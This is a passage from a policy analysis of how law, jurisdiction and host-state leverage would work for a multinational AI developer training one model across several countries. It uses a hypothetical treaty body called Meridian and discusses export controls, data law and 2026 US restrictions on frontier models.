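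Each of these supercomputers is in one country, but the EU's planned AI gigafactories may have sites in several. The Council of the EU added this option while negotiating the amendment to the EuroHPC Regulation. EuroHPC has been able to support gigafactories since 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). The call for bids opened in July (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)).

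A company called the coordinator signs the hosting agreement for the whole gigafactory. It must be incorporated in one member state and controlled from within the EU, according to the amending text on EU Monitor. If a gigafactory had sites in Spain and Portugal, EuroHPC would deal with one company, but Spanish and Portuguese law would still apply to the buildings. This is manageable because both countries share EU rules on data, trade and AI. A project that included Canada or Japan would not have those shared rules.

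### Data embassies

Estonia keeps copies of important state records, including its population register, on servers in Luxembourg so that the government can keep working if it loses its computers at home. A 2017 treaty gives the server rooms protection similar to an embassy's. Luxembourg's officials may enter only with Estonia's consent and may not search or seize the equipment. The two governments made a special treaty because the ordinary rules on embassies protect diplomatic missions, and a room of servers without diplomats might not have counted as one.

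Saudi Arabia proposed a commercial version in April 2025, in a draft Global AI Hub Law. It describes three kinds of hub:

- A **private hub** is a data centre that a foreign government uses for itself, under its own law.
- An **extended hub** is a data centre that a company runs under the law of a foreign government, which must first reach an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In a **virtual hub**, a provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign country, and Saudi courts help to enforce that country's court orders.

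A data embassy works well for a single government, which can bring its own law. A developer founded by nine governments has no national law of its own, so its members would have to choose one country's law or write their own rules. A host country may also be more wary of a huge AI data centre than of a room of backup files.

### One model trained in three countries

Suppose several governments set up an AI developer, Meridian, by treaty. Its data centres in Finland, Canada and Japan train one model together. Each site has a full copy of the weights, and the sites exchange updates to them every ten seconds. When one site runs short of electricity, software moves work to another within minutes.

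Two months into the training run, someone uses the account of an engineer in Japan to copy the weights from the Finnish site. The table shows which law would apply and which authorities would be responsible under four possible designs. In the first three, Meridian has immunities like CERN's.

| Question | Territorial law at each site | One law, fixed by where most of the work lies | Joint safety regime | National companies under a treaty committee |
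|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety law | Each host's | The chosen country's | Common rules that all three hosts certify | Each company's national law, plus the committee's directives |
| Data law | Each host's | The chosen country's, if the EU allows it | Each host's | Each company's national law |
| Labour law | Each host's | The chosen country's, for some matters | Each host's | Each company's national law |
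| Export law | Each host's | The chosen country's | Each host's | National law, plus the committee's consent |
| Who inspects | The host, with Meridian's consent | The chosen country, at all sites | All three hosts together | The host, without needing consent |
| Who investigates the theft | Finland, with Japan's help | Finland, with Japan's help | Finland, with Japan's help | Finland, with Japan's help |
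| Who must hear of it | The authorities that each host's law names | The chosen country's authorities | All three regulators at once | National authorities, then the committee |

### Where territorial law breaks down

Territorial law is good enough for whatever stays in one place, such as sprinklers, cooling systems and most of the staff. The developer's data centres are thousands of kilometres apart, so, unlike at CERN, no electrician works at two sites on the same day.

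The training run is harder to assign to one country. Canada might require tests for dangerous abilities during training while Japan does not. If the software then moved the Canadian share of the work to Japan, the Canadian rule might stop applying, although the model would be the same. Canadian inspectors could find the machines idle. Meridian could also move work deliberately to avoid a rule.

Export law could stop the run. At one exchange every ten seconds, each site sends out its changes 8,640 times a day. Training would be impossible if a host required a separate licence for each transfer, so the host would have to license the whole run or exempt Meridian. Copying ECMWF's exemption might not be enough, because it covers "goods", and a court might decide that weights sent through a cable are not goods.

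EU law restricts transfers of personal data to international organizations as well as to foreign countries. A Finnish hospital that gave patient records to Meridian would therefore need a legal basis for the transfer, even if the records stayed in Finland. Federated learning, which the article *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* recommends, would keep the records in Finland. But models can memorise parts of their training data, so the weights sent to the other sites could still reveal some of it.

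Finnish police would investigate the theft because the copying took place in Finland. They would need Meridian's consent to enter the building and probably to read the access logs, which would count as archives. Meridian might hesitate to consent if the logs showed that its security had been poor, so its treaty should oblige it to hand over such logs within hours. CERN's rules on police pursuit would not help because they let an officer follow a suspect into the next building, and this thief may never have been in Finland.

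### One law for each training run

CERN's preponderant share test applies a single country's working conditions to each contract. Meridian could do the same for each training run, using the law of the country that provides the most computing time.

Suppose a run lasts 100 days, and for 30 of them a power shortage moves half of Finland's work to Canada.

| | Planned share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
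| Finland | 40% | 34% |
| Canada | 35% | 41% |
| Japan | 25% | 25% |

If the governing law depended on each country's actual share of the work, nobody would know until the end of a run whether Finnish or Canadian law had applied. CERN avoids this by fixing the law at the start, and Meridian could do the same. But with three hosts, the largest share may be well under half. In this case, Finnish law would govern a run even though Meridian had planned from the start to do 60% of the work elsewhere.

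Meridian would also have a reason to give slightly more work to the host with the weakest safety rules. Canada and Japan would be unwise to accept that for a model that could harm their citizens. Finland could not replace EU data protection law with Canadian law on its own authority. France needed the EU's permission even for the much narrower exception at CERN.

The test is more useful for a small group of engineers who travel between the sites. They could keep one set of rules on pay and working time for the whole run. The test would not help with the theft, because France and Switzerland never applied it to criminal law.

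### A joint safety regime

CERN writes its own radiation rules, which the French and Swiss authorities must both certify. If Meridian wrote its own safety rules and its three hosts all certified them, the same rules would apply wherever the software sent the work. Inspectors could follow the run through shared logs and visit the sites together. Meridian would report the theft to all three regulators at once, so no host would depend on another to pass on the news. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy recommend more generally that democracies adopt common incident reporting standards.

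The speed of review would be a problem. A French institute questioned CERN for more than two years about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, while AI developers often release new models within months of each other. Instead of reviewing each model, the regulators could certify Meridian's testing methods and limits in advance and let Meridian apply them.

CERN's rules must also be equivalent to national regulations, but a country with no binding rules on AI training would have nothing to compare Meridian's rules with, so the three governments would first have to agree on a minimum standard.

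They would also need to decide who can stop a run. If the Japanese regulator could halt only the Japanese site, training would continue at the other two. If it could halt all three, one country could stop the project over a risk that the others thought small. A reasonable compromise would let any regulator pause the whole run for a few days, but require at least two of the three to agree to any extension.

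### National companies under a treaty committee

Under the Treaty of Almelo, ordinary companies enrich uranium and a committee of governments must approve sensitive decisions. Meridian could likewise consist of a Finnish, a Canadian and a Japanese company, none of them with legal immunities. Finnish police with a warrant could then enter the data centre and take the logs, so this design handles the theft best.

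The committee could not approve each exchange of weights when one happens every ten seconds, so it would have to authorise each run in advance and set conditions on where the weights may go and who may access them. It could keep its vetoes for rarer decisions, such as adding a site or publishing the weights.

This design would share a weakness with Urenco, where the Dutch took years to tell their partners about Khan. Someone who steals weights can use them within hours, so the treaty would need a strict deadline for reporting a theft to the other governments. The companies would also have to obey their national courts. If a publisher sued the Canadian company over copyright, a judge might order it to hand over or delete its copy of the model, even if the committee objected.

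A combination would probably work better than any one design. Meridian could have a joint safety regime for its training runs, territorial law for buildings, staff and crimes, and a committee for irreversible decisions, such as releasing the weights. Its immunity could then be narrow, because it needs protection against a host state that wants to seize the weights, but not against a labour inspector or a theft investigation.

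### What no host agreement can remove

**American export rules can apply to advanced AI chips even after a foreign buyer has installed them.** They can also apply to many chips made outside the United States with American technology. If Meridian wanted to move used chips from Finland to a fourth country, it might need an American licence, even if all its hosts had exempted it from their own controls. A treaty cannot bind the United States unless the United States joins it. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the gigafactories will also use American chips, so European projects have the same weakness.

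The rules also change quickly. In May 2025 the US government withdrew a worldwide licensing system that would have covered chips and the weights of some advanced models. In January 2026 it began to consider some sales of advanced chips to China case by case, after years of refusing them. Its order to Anthropic in June showed that it can also restrict access to a finished model by nationality.

**Courts can give orders to a parent company.** Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider under US jurisdiction that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. If Meridian rented its Finnish data centre from a subsidiary of an American company, an American court could order the parent to produce files from Finland. Even if Finland had promised that Meridian's property was immune whoever held it, that promise would not bind the American court. Meridian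 could reduce the risk by owning its machines, or by encrypting its stored files and keeping the keys itself.

**The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market**, wherever it trained the model. The developer's duties include publishing a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, it also has to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026.

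Meridian would therefore have to deal with the Commission even if it replaced its Finnish site with one in Australia. The Act's exemption for international organizations covers only certain uses of AI in police and judicial cooperation with the EU. If Meridian had immunity in Europe, it might be able to resist a fine, but the Commission could still require it to withdraw the model from the EU market.

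## Does having several hosts weaken any one government's leverage?

Having several hosts weakens a government's leverage if the organization can manage without that government's site. If the organization needs every site, each new host is another government that can stop its work. A government can also have leverage over sites in other countries. For example, the United States has leverage over most advanced AI because it controls exports of the chips that AI runs on.

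### Four things a host can do

- **Stop work on its soil.** A host can cut the electricity or order the machines off within hours. It can reverse this just as quickly, which makes it a convenient threat in negotiations.
- **Seize or copy what is there.** A host can give back chips it has seized, but nobody can check that it has deleted every copy of the model weights.
- **Withhold permits for growth.** The existing site keeps running, so the host may not be breaking any promise.
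- **End its agreement.** This is slow, since CERN's hosts must give two years' notice and the Netherlands must give the European Space Agency three. The organization can use that time to move whatever is movable.

An AI developer constantly needs new capacity, so permits matter more to it than to most laboratories. Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Tawil estimate that a year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. At that rate, a host that delayed one gigawatt of capacity for a year would cost the project $5.5 billion, even if it didn't interfere with any machines.

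An organization with spare capacity in another host state can move its work there after a stoppage, or build where permits come faster. It has no similar remedy once a host has copied its AI model weights.

### Three hosts with a 10% risk each

Suppose three countries each host one site, and each has a 10% chance of obstructing the project over some period, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them obstructs it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%.

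| Sites the project needs | What stops it | Chance of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one host | 27.1% |
| Any two | Two or more hosts | 2.8% |
| Any one | All three hosts | 0.1% |

With a single host, the risk would be 10%. Spreading the project across three hosts nearly triples that risk if it needs all three sites, and cuts it by almost three-quarters if any two are enough.

How much a host can threaten also depends on how many sites the project needs. If a $300 billion project needs all three of its sites, each host can threaten the whole $300 billion. If any two are enough, a host acting alone can threaten only to impose the cost and delay of moving its share of the work.

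Having more hosts makes secrecy harder to protect. If each of three sites holds a full copy of the weights and each host has an independent 10% chance of seizing its copy, the chance that at least one copy is seized is again 27.1%. Splitting the model between the sites reverses the two risks, because a host that seizes one third of the model cannot use it, but the project cannot run without that third.

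| How the project holds the weights | Chance of a stoppage | Chance that hosts obtain a usable copy |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy at each site, any one site enough | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| One-third of the model at each site | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Encrypted, with a key that any two hosts can rebuild | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The split key in the last row protects model weights only in storage, although it looks like the best compromise. When several sites train or run the same model, the situation is closer to the first row.

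### What spare capacity costs

Two sites can take over a third site's work only if they have enough spare capacity. A project with three equal sites has to buy one and a half times the compute it needs to be able to run at full speed on any two of them, and three times the compute it needs to do so on any one.

Leicht estimates that the chips and data centres for a frontier project would cost $275 to $300 billion. On that estimate, the first kind of protection would cost roughly another $140 to $150 billion and the second another $550 to $600 billion. A project would probably accept slower work during a stoppage rather than pay for either, which leaves each host with some leverage.

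Adding hosts makes the same proportion of spare capacity more effective at preventing a stoppage. With nine sites, any six of which are enough, the project still buys one and a half times the capacity it needs, but the chance of a stoppage falls from 2.8% to 0.8%. However, the chance of losing at least one full copy of the weights rises from 27.1% to 61.3%. A project could limit this risk by keeping full copies at two or three sites and using the others for experiments on smaller models.

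### When hosts are unequal or act together

Forethought would put half of its project's compute in the United States. If two other countries hosted a quarter each and the project needed 60% of the total to keep going, the United States could stop it alone, just as it could if it hosted everything. The other two could stop it only by withdrawing together. If each of the three had an independent 10% chance of withdrawing, the chance of a stoppage would be 10.9%, with 10 points of that coming from the United States.

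Hosts are also unlikely to act independently. The table compares the original case, in which they do, with two others. In one, two of the hosts are close allies that always make the same choice. In the other, an outside power has a 5% chance of persuading all three hosts to obstruct the project at once, and otherwise they act independently.

| | All three sites needed | Any two enough | Any one enough |
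|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hosts | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Two hosts always act together | 19.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% chance of pressure on all three | 30.7% | 7.7% | 5.1% |

Outside pressure does the most damage to the design that looked safest, a project that can run on any one of its sites. Such a project becomes about fifty times more likely to stop, because spare sites don't help when every host obstructs it for the same reason.

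According to Brookings, Washington could press all the members of such a project together by attaching conditions to chip licences, demanding stricter terms in cloud contracts, or using its security relationships to discourage governments from taking part. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft American letter to 35 governments about Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Under the draft, members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The State Department may never have sent the letter, whose immediate target was a Chinese-led organization, but the wording could also cover a joint project by American allies.

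A war can also hit sites under more than one government. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

### Why a host gains power after construction

Before a company builds, governments compete to attract it, and it can demand tax breaks and quick permits. Once it has built a mine or a tunnel, it cannot move it, so the government can ask for more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain* in 1971, when many governments were renegotiating the terms of foreign-owned mines and oilfields. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, where governments can more easily regulate and inspect a firm that has sunk money into their territory than one that serves them from abroad.

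This supports building in several countries, since a developer with only one site has no alternative when the host changes the terms. But a data centre developer loses bargaining power more slowly than a mining company. About 80% of the initial spending goes on chips and other computing equipment, which operators replace every three to six years. For a $5 billion site, that equipment would cost about $4 billion. If the host demanded too much, the developer could put the next generation of chips in another country, and the host might be left with an expensive building and outdated computers.

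CERN cannot move its 27-kilometre tunnel, so the theory fits CERN better than it fits an AI developer that can get permits and electricity elsewhere.

### More hosts can mean more vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis used the term *veto player* for anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their aims differ more.

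If every host has a veto, no host can easily make the organization do something new, such as train a model for its army, but each can block something the others want. A veto is most useful to a government that is happy with things as they are. That government could also withhold its vote on an urgent safety measure to get a concession on something else.

A government's leverage depends on voting rules as well as on where the sites are. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could block a major decision alone, because it would hold 52% of the votes and such decisions need two-thirds. Any other founder would need allies to block one. Whatever the outcome of a vote, a host still controls the local electricity supply and may still depend on another country for chips.

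### Power without hosting

In *Weaponized interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman explain how a government can gain power over a network that stretches far beyond its borders. Many networks grow unevenly, so most of their traffic comes to depend on a few central points. A state can exploit those points if it has legal authority over them and institutions able to use that authority. It can collect information that passes through them, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or cut others off, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

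SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, used to keep full copies of its messages in both the Netherlands and Virginia. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained data from the Virginia copy by subpoena. SWIFT later stopped storing messages between European banks there, but in 2010 the EU agreed to keep supplying data on request.

Moving the data did even less to limit the United States' ability to have banks cut off from SWIFT. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. The EU opposed those sanctions, but SWIFT could not risk American penalties, which it faced wherever it kept its computers.

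An AI project has similar weak points:

- **Chips.** Three hosts that all use Nvidia's chips depend on the same American export authorities.
- **Cloud firms.** A project that rents computers from one American company in Finland and Japan has two hosts but only one supplier.
- **Models.** A country that uses an American model through the internet can lose it overnight, even if it has plenty of data centres of its own.

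Allies of the United States have chokepoints too. Leicht suggests that a coalition could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips if Washington blocked sales to its project. Part of the aim would be to make Nvidia lobby for the coalition, since Nvidia cannot produce chips without these supplies. Brookings advises against using chokepoints to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation the allies want to avoid. Leicht also calls the tactic highly risky, and an ally would use up leverage it might need for something else.

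### What the United States restricted in 2026

The United States had controlled exports of advanced chips for years, and in June 2026 it extended those controls to the use of finished models. Its reasons at first had little to do with other countries' AI projects.

On 2 June an executive order set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before their release. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to them. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

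The US government was worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method it had seen found only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It still complied and switched off both models for everyone.

The restrictions then eased in stages:

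- **26 June.** The government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. They were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On the same day another developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials.
- **30 June.** The government lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic had made commitments on security, according to DW. Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day.
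- **July.** The administration was still deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported.
- **October.** The government had still not published its framework for frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a licensing system in practice and noted that nobody outside could tell whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

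The order lasted 18 days. Its legal basis was uncertain, because the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order. Anthropic still complied without waiting for a judge to rule.

The licence requirement covered access by foreigners anywhere, so running the models in data centres abroad, such as in Helsinki, would not have kept them available. Bostrom's proposed AGI company would have the same weakness if it came under American law, even if many other countries hosted its computers. A project with its own models and no American parent company would be safer from an order like this, but it would still need chips.

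Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a stricter US chip rule, in force since 19 November. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also adds licence requirements for such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operators. A multinational project that chose Singapore as a neutral host would therefore probably need the US government's permission to equip its site.

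BIS (2026), the agency responsible, said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Its main target is China, but using several hosts to escape American control is close to what it is meant to prevent.

Using a chokepoint has drawbacks. Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that the June order alarmed European and Canadian leaders. War on the Rocks warned that each unpredictable interruption pushes foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. This gives Washington a reason for restraint, but perhaps not a strong one. Leicht thinks that in June officials did not even consider the effects on allies.

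### Which cases support the claim

The organizations that already have several hosts, or depend on several governments, give mixed support to the idea that a spread weakens each government.

| Case | Evidence | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | The Future Circular Collider needs approval from both hosts, and either can end the Franco-Swiss convention by ending its own agreement with CERN. | No |
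| Basel-Mulhouse airport | France taxed a Swiss airline there although Switzerland appoints half the board. | No |
| European Space Agency | The EU moved a Galileo security centre out of Britain, but ESA has no easy substitute for its launch site in French Guiana. | Partly |
| SKA Observatory | Neither telescope can do the other's work, so Australia and South Africa can each stop part of the observations. | No |
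| European Spallation Source | The organization could replace Denmark's data centre but not Sweden's neutron source. | For Denmark only |
| Urenco | The Dutch had little leverage over fuel for Brazil because their partners could supply it, but Khan got the designs through a Dutch subcontractor. | For supply, not for secrecy |
| European weather centre | It moved its supercomputers to Italy when Britain's offers of a new site were inadequate. | Yes |

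Computers are easier to replace than tunnels or telescopes, so the weather centre is probably the best guide for an AI developer. But the centre moved its machines because it had run out of space. It had years to prepare, and Britain was not trying to stop it. None of these hosts has seized an organization's main facility, so the cases are a poor guide to seizure, the most serious threat.

### What a host loses by defecting

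Supporters of spreading a project across several hosts can reply that a host may be able to seize its own site but would then lose the rest of the project. Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and computers irrevocably. Members would also own shares in the project, and a government that left early would lose what it had paid in.

Suppose a host expects $100 billion in benefits if it stays. If it seized its site, it would lose those benefits but gain $30 billion worth of chips and a copy of a model that might earn only $10 billion, because newer models would soon overtake it. The host would be $60 billion worse off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model running in a local data centre falls behind without continued access to its developer.

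This is a good argument, and it also applies to hosts that only want to pause work, since their partners could send the next investment elsewhere. But it works only if the partners can carry on without the defecting host and are willing to exclude it. If they need its site, they may prefer to make concessions.

An outside power could also compensate the host for its loss. In the example, this would take more than $60 billion in money or favours. Leicht expects the United States to try this with individual members. It could, for instance, offer a close ally large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse.

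The argument is weakest if the project succeeds in building AGI, because a host that took a model able to design its own successors would no longer need its partners to keep the model up to date. The host would still need enough chips to run the model, and under Forethought's plan the United States would have half of the chips.
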